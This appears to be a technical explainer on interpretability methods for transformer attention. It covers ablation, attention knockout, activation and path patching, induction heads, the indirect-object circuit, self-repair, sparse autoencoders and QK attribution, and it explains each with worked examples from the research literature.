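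For the Aunt Sally text, removing each of the 14 tokens in turn takes 14 short runs, so there is little reason to approximate the result. Removing words or sentences is also the only option in the table that works for closed models, if the interface returns token probabilities or the user samples enough answers to estimate them. Removing tokens one at a time takes a lot of compute for long documents, but removing whole sentences or paragraphs first can narrow the search. If the text may repeat a clue, it helps to remove groups of tokens as well as single ones.

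Gradients and LRP are more practical for long prompts with an open model. LRP is better for showing which words counted against the answer, but only if someone has written and tested rules for that model's layers. Plain gradient methods remain an alternative for a general ranking of input words, for the reasons Bastings and Filippova gave for preferring saliency to attention.

Several of these methods need softmax weights, which many recent models produce in only some of their layers. In Kimi K3, for example, rollout would have to omit the linear attention layers, which are the majority. AT2 would also lack weights from those layers, but training it would show how well the available weights predict the effect of removing text.

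## Intervening on attention to find out what it causes

A score for each input token can show that "Sally" mattered to a prediction without showing which attention heads carried the information. To find those heads, researchers change one part of the model's calculation and compare the new output with the original. An early intervention, in 2019, was to shuffle the attention weights. Newer methods can change a single head, the link between two positions, or one head's influence on another.

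All these methods must replace what they remove, and the choice of replacement can change the result. They also differ in how much of the original run they hold fixed. Researchers often measure the outcome by the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one.

### Removing a head

Ablation replaces a head's output with another value and recalculates everything after the head, leaving the text and all earlier layers unchanged. If the logit for "Sally" falls, the head affected it, either directly or through later layers. The result doesn't show which earlier token the information came from.

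The simplest replacement for a head's output is zero. Another is the head's average output over a sample of texts. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit for "Sally" in the Aunt Sally text and 1.5 on average in similar texts, because it raises the logits of names in general. If the outputs of later parts of the model don't change in response, replacing the head's output with zero lowers the logit by 2.0. Replacing it with the average lowers the logit by only 0.5, which is the part of the head's effect specific to this text.

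Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output and that later parts of the model may depend on the usual output. Their results with zero were noisy, so they used average outputs instead. But an average preserves whatever the sampled texts have in common. One name always occurred twice in the sentences they studied, so an average over those sentences would still have carried the information that a name was repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

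A third option is to insert the head's output from an unrelated text. The model does at least produce this output, but it brings in information from the other text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between them, so a single replacement is not enough.

### Blocking attention between two positions

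In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked particular attention links between positions instead of disabling whole heads. Their method, attention knockout, sets the attention score from one position to another to minus infinity in every head of a layer, just as the causal mask does for later positions. The heads still run and can use their other links.

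"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" (Geva et al., 2023) tested a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with six billion on sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". Each model was tested on about 1,200 sentences that it already completed correctly. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So the last position receives information about the relation ("is owned by") first, and then information about the subject.

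A large drop shows that the prediction depended on information moving directly between those positions in those layers. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the information may have moved earlier or through a third position. Geva and colleagues blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J to reduce this problem.

Blocking a position also increases the remaining attention weights, so blocking an attention sink can do damage, as deleting it does. Value zeroing avoids this because it doesn't change the weights.

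The experiment doesn't show that the model used the subject's words themselves. Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the subject's last token into vocabulary items and found related words, such as "Marvel" and "Stark" for "Iron Man". When they removed the outputs of early MLPs at that position, the share of related words fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they removed attention outputs. When the answer ranked first in the output of an attention layer at the last position, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. In these cases, the attention heads selected one fact about the subject from many.

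The early MLPs may not be as important in all models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than MLPs to recalling facts at the subject's last token.

### Swapping in activations from a second prompt

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. For the Aunt Sally text, the second prompt might replace "Sally" with "Mary", as long as each name is one token and the positions line up. The researcher runs the second prompt, saves one head's output at the final "Aunt", and inserts it at the same place while running the first prompt. The first prompt's text and the computation before the insertion stay the same, and the model recalculates everything after it.

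If the logit for "Sally" falls and the logit for "Mary" rises, the head's output carries information about the name, and the prediction depends on that information. This finding is more specific than what ablation shows. Busigin and Pinter's experiments on split words used the same method.

The second prompt determines what the test can detect. If both prompts call for a name, a head that only signals that some name should come next does the same thing in both, so swapping its output changes nothing, however important the head is. To detect that head, the second prompt would have to call for something other than a name. But if the second prompt differs in several ways, the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

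### Patching a single path

A head's output can affect the logits directly, or it can change where a later head attends. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates these routes. To test whether an early head affects the query of a later one, it goes through these steps:

1. Run the original prompt and the second prompt, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with the early head's output from the second prompt. Freeze all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLPs and normalisation steps respond.
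3. Save the query that the later head computes in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only that query, and let everything after it respond.

The change in the logit difference measures the effect of this one route. The same method can test a head's direct effect on the logits by treating the final residual stream vector as the receiver.

A "direct" route here can still pass through MLPs. Freezing the other heads also produces a combination of activations that might never occur in a normal run. The method can show that a route carries an influence, but the model's answer might not change if the early head were missing, since other heads might respond to its absence.

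### Induction heads

The best-established result from such experiments concerns induction heads, which make token B more likely after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in small models, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied them in larger ones in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. In the Aunt Sally text, it would work as follows:

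1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 6 ("Sally") attends to position 5 ("Aunt"). It adds the information "the token before this one was 'Aunt'" to the vector at position 6.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 14 (the second "Aunt") computes a query that matches positions preceded by "Aunt".
3. The key at position 6 contains that information, so position 6 receives a large weight.
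4. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to and raises the logit for "Sally".

The head's attention to "Sally" therefore depends on the word before it. The name "Sally" barely affects the match, but it determines what the head writes. A model with one attention layer can't do this, because its keys contain no information about which token came before.

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by giving models repeated sequences of random tokens. To count as one, a head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. Because the tokens were random, the head couldn't rely on which words usually go together.

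"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also made a larger claim, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. The paper measured this ability by comparing the log-probability the model gave to the correct token at the 500th position and at the 50th. During a short period early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the 500th token's average advantage grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. An advantage of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, except in one-layer models, which showed little improvement.

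Two changes that appear together could have a common cause. For example, perhaps models first learn to combine heads across layers at this point, which would make other mechanisms possible too. The researchers therefore changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, which removes the need for a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before.

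The strongest evidence comes from ablation, in which a head's output was set to zero while all later attention patterns were kept as they were in the original run. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. However, a previous-token head helps induction by changing where a later head attends. Because the patterns were fixed, removing the previous-token head left the induction head's attention unchanged, so the ablation missed this effect.

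Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence for each type of model:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The researchers ablated heads in the small models, which had up to six layers, but did no ablations on the large ones, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Even in the small models, removing most other heads oddly appeared to increase in-context learning by this measure. A damaged model may predict the 50th token worse, which leaves more room for improvement by the 500th.

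Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the mechanism in two-layer models by replacing heads' attention patterns with simple rules and comparing the damage with that of removing the head. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, a rule that attended to the first token and to exact repeats avoided about 65%, and matching two preceding tokens added another 10%. The simple rules therefore capture nearly all of the effect of the previous-token head's attention, but miss about a quarter of the effect of the induction head's. Some of the missing part may be the looser matching that larger models also show.

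Later work extends the causal evidence to larger models than the original ablations covered, but only for artificial token sequences designed to be learned from the context, not for ordinary text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The two smaller models fell to chance at predicting these sequences, while the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

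### A circuit with several kinds of heads

Induction heads also appear in a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in the smallest GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Researchers still use the task as a benchmark, partly because the model makes mistakes on it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

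The circuit contains 26 heads of seven kinds:

| Kind of head | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Marks "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is repeated, and where it was |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steers later heads away from "John" |
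| Name mover | Final "to" | Mostly "Mary" | Raises the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | Mostly "Mary" | Lowers the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Varies | Largely takes over if the name movers are missing |

The researchers used path patching to work backwards from the logits. They found three name movers, which gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and then found four S-inhibition heads that affected the name movers' queries. Patching the path from these heads to the queries made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". A name mover's attention map highlights "Mary", but the model avoids "John" because of other heads that attend to "John".

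They then used activation patching to find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on. It could be the repeated name itself or the position of its first occurrence. They took these heads' outputs from sentences with different names, with the two names in the first clause swapped, or with both changes, and measured the logit difference in the original sentence:

| Information about the name | Position information as in the original | Position information reversed |
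|---|---|---|
| As in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model preferred "John". Both kinds of information matter, but position matters about twice as much. The induction heads in this circuit help by supplying that position rather than by copying the next token. So a head's behaviour on repeated random tokens does not fully show what it does elsewhere.

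To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average. The remaining heads still produced 87% of the logit difference. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers did comparably well, so this test can't show that a circuit is complete. The researchers also searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the full model and the circuit differently. The largest gap they found was 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out something important. It also explains little about the MLPs, although the model couldn't do the task without those after the first layer.

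The circuit did help predict a mistake. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% originally and 0.4% when they added an extra "John" instead. This supports the explanation, although it applies to one small model and a narrow set of sentences. Franco and colleagues later found that the circuit changes with the structure of the prompt.

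### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated, an effect researchers call self-repair. Some of these heads had contributed little to the answer before, and one negative name mover even began to push the output towards the right name.

Wang and colleagues at first suspected that this backup behavior came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model and so encourages backups. McGrath and colleagues then found it in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they removed one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less.

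Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They compared the loss of a head's direct effect on the right token's logit with the actual change in that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

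Some self-repair happens even when no other head or MLP changes its output. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head often makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains is scaled up. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the remaining vector is scaled up by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02, or 9.69, so it has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Replacing a head's output with zero can exaggerate this effect. For one head they chose as an illustration, zeroing the output sometimes raised the right token's logit even where the head had been raising it.

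If ablating a head has no measurable effect, that is only weak evidence that the head does nothing, because another head may have taken over or may have been doing the same job all along. According to Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. This method can't distinguish a useless head from one whose job another head can do.

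The name movers supplied most of the answer in the normal run, but the model would have given nearly the same answer without them. A direct effect measures what they supplied, and an ablation measures how much the answer depended on them, so both are worth reporting. Removing likely substitutes together can also reveal a role that removing each alone hides. A large drop after an ablation is stronger evidence that a head matters, but only if other replacement values give a similar result and removing random heads doesn't.

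### Raising attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya tested whether a model would use its context better if it attended more to function words, which they defined as articles, common prepositions and punctuation. Such words might relay information along a sentence. Dangal and Shakya added a fixed number to the attention score of every function word before the softmax, in every head and layer.

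With the largest bias, average attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B. The model's use of context did not improve overall:

| Model | Random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement at any distance |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement at any distance |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse by up to 5.03 percentage points |
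| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better by 1.6 points on average at 10 to 30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40 to 90; close to zero overall |

The harm to Llama-3.2-3B is a preliminary finding because it rests on two seeds. The paper also doesn't clearly define the outcome behind these percentage points, so their size is hard to judge. It checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and even there the rise was small in absolute terms, from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT. At 40 to 90 tokens, the bias may have moved too little attention to have an effect. None of the models had more than about three billion parameters.

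Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models whose average attention fades faster with distance are worse at recalling facts. Each text contained a target fact and three similar ones, and a model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded 84.0% of the time and Llama-3.2-1B 58.5%. Attention fades more slowly in OPT, so this result is what one would expect if fading did hurt recall, although the paper presents it as the opposite. Both models improved as the distance grew, from about 36% at 10 tokens, which is better evidence against fading as the cause. Even this is uncertain, because changing the distance to the target also changed the spacing between the facts.

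The biasing experiment is still evidence against treating average attention as a cause. If a higher average were enough to make a model use its context better, raising it should have helped more consistently. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter through the information in their vectors, not through how much attention they receive. That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which shows only that this particular increase didn't help.

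Particular heads could still matter a great deal, because an average over all heads hardly reflects them. GPT-2's three name movers each give "Mary" a weight of about 0.59, but together they add only 0.012 to the average over the model's 144 heads. A uniform bias also affects heads with different functions at once. Attending more to a comma might help one head but draw a name mover away from "Mary", so the two effects could cancel out. Testing this would require biasing selected heads or changing particular properties in a head's queries and keys, neither of which Dangal and Shakya did.

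## Explaining why a head attended to a token

To change one property in a head's queries or keys, a researcher must know which properties the head responds to. The attention score is a single number, so the researcher can't identify those properties from the score alone. But the head computes the score from two residual stream vectors, each a sum of parts. If the parts correspond to recognisable properties of the text, the researcher can split the score into contributions from pairs of properties, one from each vector.

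### Describing a vector as a sum of features

A feature is a direction in a model's internal vectors that represents a recognisable property of the text, such as "this is a first name". A vector's individual entries usually don't correspond to such properties. Liu and Deng (2026) say in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that this is probably because a model represents more features than its vectors have independent directions, so the features have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

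A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate the overlapping features. Researchers train it on vectors from a finished language model, which stays unchanged. It works in two stages:

$$z = \sigma(x\,W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = z\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns a vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$ of activations, one for each feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining activation by its feature's direction, then adds up the results and a constant bias vector to get $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$, plus a penalty for using many features at once.

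Suppose the vectors have two entries and the autoencoder has no bias and has learned three directions: (1, 0) for "first name", (0.6, 0.8) for "follows a title" and (0, 1) for "plural". It might describe the vector (2.3, 1.6) with activations of 1, 2 and 0. These give (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0).

Because the autoencoder doesn't name its features, researchers label each one by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or by asking a language model to summarise those texts.

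### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues used such features to break down attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a method they call QK attribution. It relies on the score being bilinear, which means that if either vector is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the scores that the parts would produce. Let the query position have features with activations $a_m$ and the key position features with activations $c_n$, and let $v_m$ and $v_n$ be the features' directions. Then

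$$\text{score} = \sum_{m,n} a_m\, c_n\, \underbrace{\frac{v_m\,(W_Q W_K^{T})\,v_n^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}}_{\text{interaction strength}} \;+\; \text{bias terms} \;+\; \text{error terms}$$

The interaction strength of two features depends only on the weights of the model and the autoencoder. The text determines how active each feature is. Here is an example with two invented features at each position and their activations in brackets:

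| Query feature | Key feature | Interaction strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A name comes next" (2) | "First name" (3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "A name comes next" (2) | "Relative" (1) | 0 | 0 |
| "Family" (1) | "First name" (3) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "Family" (1) | "Relative" (1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The contributions add up to 3.7. If the bias and error terms are zero, this is the whole score, and removing "first name" from the key would reduce it to 0.4.

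In a real model, many features are active at each position. Fifty on each side would give 2,500 pairs, so researchers sort the contributions by size and read the largest. If the product of the query-side bias and a key feature is large, that feature raises a position's attention score whatever the current token is. GPT-2's query bias similarly gives the first position a high score in every text. The error terms involve whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

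The researcher also has to treat any normalisation step as a fixed scaling and, if the model uses rotary positional encoding, account for the distance between the two tokens.

### Finding the heads that matter

QK attribution explains one score in one head, so a researcher needs to know which heads are worth explaining. Kamath and colleagues start from an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence each other and the output. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the version that held attention patterns fixed. Where an influence crosses from one position to another, the share that each attention head carries is its head loading:

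$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_s\, W_V^{h} W_O^{h}\, v_t^{T}\big)\, A^{h}_{ts}$$

Here $s$ is the source feature, $t$ is the target feature, and $A^{h}_{ts}$ is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Suppose the two features have activations of 3 and 2. A head with an attention weight of 0.8 and an OV strength (the part in brackets) of 0.5 has a loading of 3 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4. A second head with a higher attention weight of 0.9 but an OV strength of only 0.1 has a loading of 0.54. The first head is the better one to explain, even though its cell in the attention map is paler.

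The formula works only if one attention layer lies between the two features. Over several layers, information can pass through a chain of heads, and with 24 heads per layer there are 13,824 possible chains of three heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by describing the residual stream with features at every layer and tracing influence one layer at a time. But each step may pass through an MLP, which isn't linear, so the traced influence may hold only for the prompt being studied.

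Even one link in the graph can depend on dozens of heads. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training existing models further with a penalty on the number of attention links, while holding the prediction loss close to its original value. The smallest GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links, with a target loss of 3.50 instead of 3.48. A seven-billion-parameter OLMo model kept 0.44%, with a target loss of 2.29 instead of 2.25. Fewer heads then contributed to each link in the graph, which made them easier to identify. But an explanation of the retrained model doesn't necessarily apply to the original, which may have used the removed attention links.

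### Case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the Aunt Sally text, the link from "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally" ran through a small set of heads. Their attention scores came from two preferences, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. To test the second, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" up or down, but only when calculating these heads' attention scores. They left the values unchanged, so the scaling could affect the heads' output only by changing where the heads attended.

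When the researchers removed the features, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is much stronger evidence than the breakdown alone, because it shows that the copying depends on this match. The researchers had to change a surprisingly large number of heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect self-repair, in which later heads attend to "Sally" when the altered ones stop.

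Information about "Aunt" first has to reach "Sally". An earlier group of heads carried it there and produced a feature for "the last token was 'Aunt'". A standard previous-token head could do this by position alone, but these heads' attention scores came mainly from a "first name" feature in the query and a "title before a name" feature in the key. Kamath and colleagues left position out of the analysis, although it probably matters, because when a text contains several titles, the heads need some way to attend from each name to the right one.

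A slightly longer prompt shows that one attention score can have several independent causes. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". Part of the head's score for "Sue" came from a "Mary" feature in the query paired with a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key. Another part came from "name of aunt or uncle" features in both the query and the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak, but they should have been strong if the head had responded to a single combined property. The explanation that the head attended to "Sue" because it follows "Mary" is therefore true but incomplete. Kamath and colleagues call even the two-part account a dramatic oversimplification, since they also found other contributions, including a general preference for names that came from the query-side bias.

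The method also helped explain how a model produces the opposite of a word. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (big). Earlier graphs showed "small" features leading to "large" features but not how the model selected this transformation. The heads connecting these features responded partly to "opposite" features in the query. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to produce words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the key had a similar but smaller effect.

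For the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, QK attribution showed the connection to 1945 that the earlier method had left out. Some heads gave higher attention scores to positions with a "correct answer" feature in any text, because of the query-side bias, and the scores rose further when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. When the researchers weakened this feature on the tokens of option B, and in some runs also added it to option A or option C, the model's answer changed, which would not happen if the model always picked the middle option.

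The most unexpected result came from a question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, two groups of heads compared the stated colour with "banana" directly:

| Stated colour | Heads for statements that fit | Heads for statements that don't fit | Answer |
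|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Higher score for "banana" | Lower score for "banana" | "Yes" |
| Red | Lower score for "banana" | Higher score for "banana" | "No" |

The two groups of heads also produce different features, one for plausible properties of things and the other for discordant statements. In the prompt with "yellow", the researchers weakened one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature to the queries of both groups. Attention to "banana" fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

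Scaling the output of a single head in either group could also change the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the first group took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through the second. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while one failed check is enough to reject it. The same heads responded to whether 18 + 5 = 23 was right, apparently by checking that 18 and 23 were five apart, without calculating the sum first. Two examples don't establish how many kinds of statement these heads can check.

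These selected cases from one model show that QK attribution can find causes that interventions then confirm, but they don't show how often it succeeds on an arbitrary prompt. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, now offers similar breakdowns for a model from outside Anthropic, the open model Qwen3-1.7B, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026). That version explains the attention of specially trained replacement units, not of the model's original heads.

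### Why the largest contribution may not be the answer

QK attribution explains scores, but a weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Suppose the first sentence ends with "Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob", and a head at the second "Aunt" has these invented scores:

| Pair of features | "visiting" | "Sally" | "Bob" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A name comes next" and "first name" | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
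| "Aunt" and "name of an aunt" | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| All other terms | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score | 0.2 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Weight, if these were the only positions | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

For "Sally", the largest contribution is 3.0, from the match between "a name comes next" and "first name". This explains why the head attends more to "Sally" than to "visiting", but not why it attends more to "Sally" than to "Bob", because "Bob" receives the same 3.0. That difference comes entirely from the smaller contribution of 1.5, which makes the weight on "Sally" 4.5 times the weight on "Bob". The other terms don't affect the weights because they are the same for every token.

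Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, use a measure called relative attention to take competition into account. It subtracts the average score of the other positions:

$$\tilde{s}_j = s_j - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i \neq j} s_i$$

where $m$ is the number of positions. For "Sally", this is 4.7 − (0.2 + 3.2)/2, or 3.0. One can do the same subtraction for each row of the table, and the two named pairs then contribute 1.5 each. A comparison with "Bob" alone would give 0 and 1.5 instead. The explanation therefore depends on the alternative one has in mind, so it helps to state it: "why 'Sally' and not 'Bob'?" is a clearer question than "why 'Sally'?".

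Kamath and colleagues can compute the contributions at every position, including negative ones that lower a competing token's score. But they can't automatically identify which negative contributions are important, so they have to look for them by hand. In a long text, a head may attend to one token mainly because a feature suppressed attention to another, thousands of positions away.

### Comparing keys that match with keys that don't

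Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train, and their features may not include the one a researcher wants to study. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property chosen in advance and find where a head represents it. They take these steps:

1. Collect many queries, each with a key that matches it in the chosen property and a key that doesn't. Keep everything else about the two keys the same as far as possible.
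2. Multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the matching key, and average the resulting tables over the sample. Do the same for the keys that don't match.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Find the main directions in the difference, on the query side and on the key side.

The averages are covariances in a loose sense, since the researchers don't subtract the means first. Suppose queries and keys have two entries. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second is 1 for singular and −1 for plural. Both values are equally common and the two properties are independent. The chosen property is the category, and in both sets of keys, grammatical number happens to agree with the query 75% of the time. The averages and their difference are

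$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The value 0.5 is 0.75 − 0.25. Grammatical number cancels because it agrees equally often in both sets, which leaves only the entry for the category. If fruit words had been singular more often in one set than in the other, the method could have mixed up the two properties.

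In a real head, the property may not correspond to single entries. Lee and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of pairs of directions, each with a strength. They keep enough pairs to account for 99% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The number of pairs kept is the rank, and the directions span the subspace that represents the property.

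The researchers first tested the method on heads for which they knew the right answer. Each head received 16 items and a selector. Each item had two hidden properties and one of ten labels. The selector shared both properties with one item, and the head had to output that item's label. The method recovered the correct rank of both properties as long as the head's 8 or 16 dimensions had room for both. When the researchers swapped both properties between two items' keys, all the attention moved from one item to the other. Swapping random subspaces of the same size usually moved much less attention. When the properties didn't fit, the head represented them in overlapping directions and the method no longer recovered their ranks.

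Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of the five categories they tested, such as fruit and animals, had a rank of one. Swapping the five-dimensional subspace between the keys of two items moved far more attention from one item to the other than swapping a random subspace did. But some attention stayed on the original item, which they take as a sign that the method missed other features.

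They also studied how models link things mentioned together. They might tell a model that the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z, and so on for nine objects, and then ask which box contains the jam. A head can find the right box by order, because the jam was in the second pair, or by identity, because that box goes with the jam. To isolate order, the researchers compared the box in the right place in the sequence with the other boxes. To isolate identity, they compared the original prompt with a copy in which "pen" replaced "jam" throughout, which kept the order the same.

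The order subspace usually had a rank of two or three, and the identity subspace a rank of nine or ten. Swapping either subspace moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces had almost no effect. These results suggest that the heads use both order and identity, as earlier work on the same task had proposed. Lee and colleagues also ran both kinds of experiment on Qwen3-4B.

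The subspaces also give a breakdown of the score. A query splits into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, and each part has its own dot product with every key:

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{q_{\text{order}}\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \frac{q_{\text{identity}}\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \frac{q_{\text{rest}}\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Lee and colleagues show the result for one head and one prompt. Identity contributed more to the score than order did, but it also had more dimensions. Some wrong boxes received positive contributions that would be easy to miss in the final weights, and part of the score remained unexplained. The paper doesn't give an average for the unexplained part, so readers can't tell how much of a typical score identity and order explain. If the two subspaces overlap, the share credited to each also depends on which one the researcher removes first.

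### Other ways to take the match apart

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that hold across texts instead of explaining one score at a time. They trained autoencoders on the output of each head in the smallest GPT-2 and searched for the pairs of input features that activate each output feature. One output feature in the first layer responded to "If" followed later by "then". Most features needed a longer list of rules, but a list of about 100 described a majority of them well. The rules worked less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all.

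Some of the rules require a token to be absent, because positions compete for attention. One feature responded to "://" followed by "com", as in a web address. If "twitter" also appeared, it drew attention away from "://" and weakened the feature. Friedman and colleagues found at least one such distractor for most of the features they checked, although distractors occurred in only 5% to 25% of the texts with the relevant pattern. In the first layer, they confirmed the effect by adding up to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text. Each copy weakened the features further. Someone who reads only the texts that activate a feature will rarely notice such a rule, because the distractor is missing from them.

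A third approach needs neither an autoencoder nor a chosen property. One can apply singular value decomposition to a head's QK matrix itself:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_q \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_k)$$

Each term multiplies a strength $\sigma_k$ by how far the query position's vector $x_q$ points along one direction and how far the key position's vector $x_k$ points along another. Computing the terms takes only one run of the model. It is not obvious that these directions should correspond to meaningful features, but Franco and colleagues proved that they do under certain conditions, and found the same in small artificial models where they could see the features directly.

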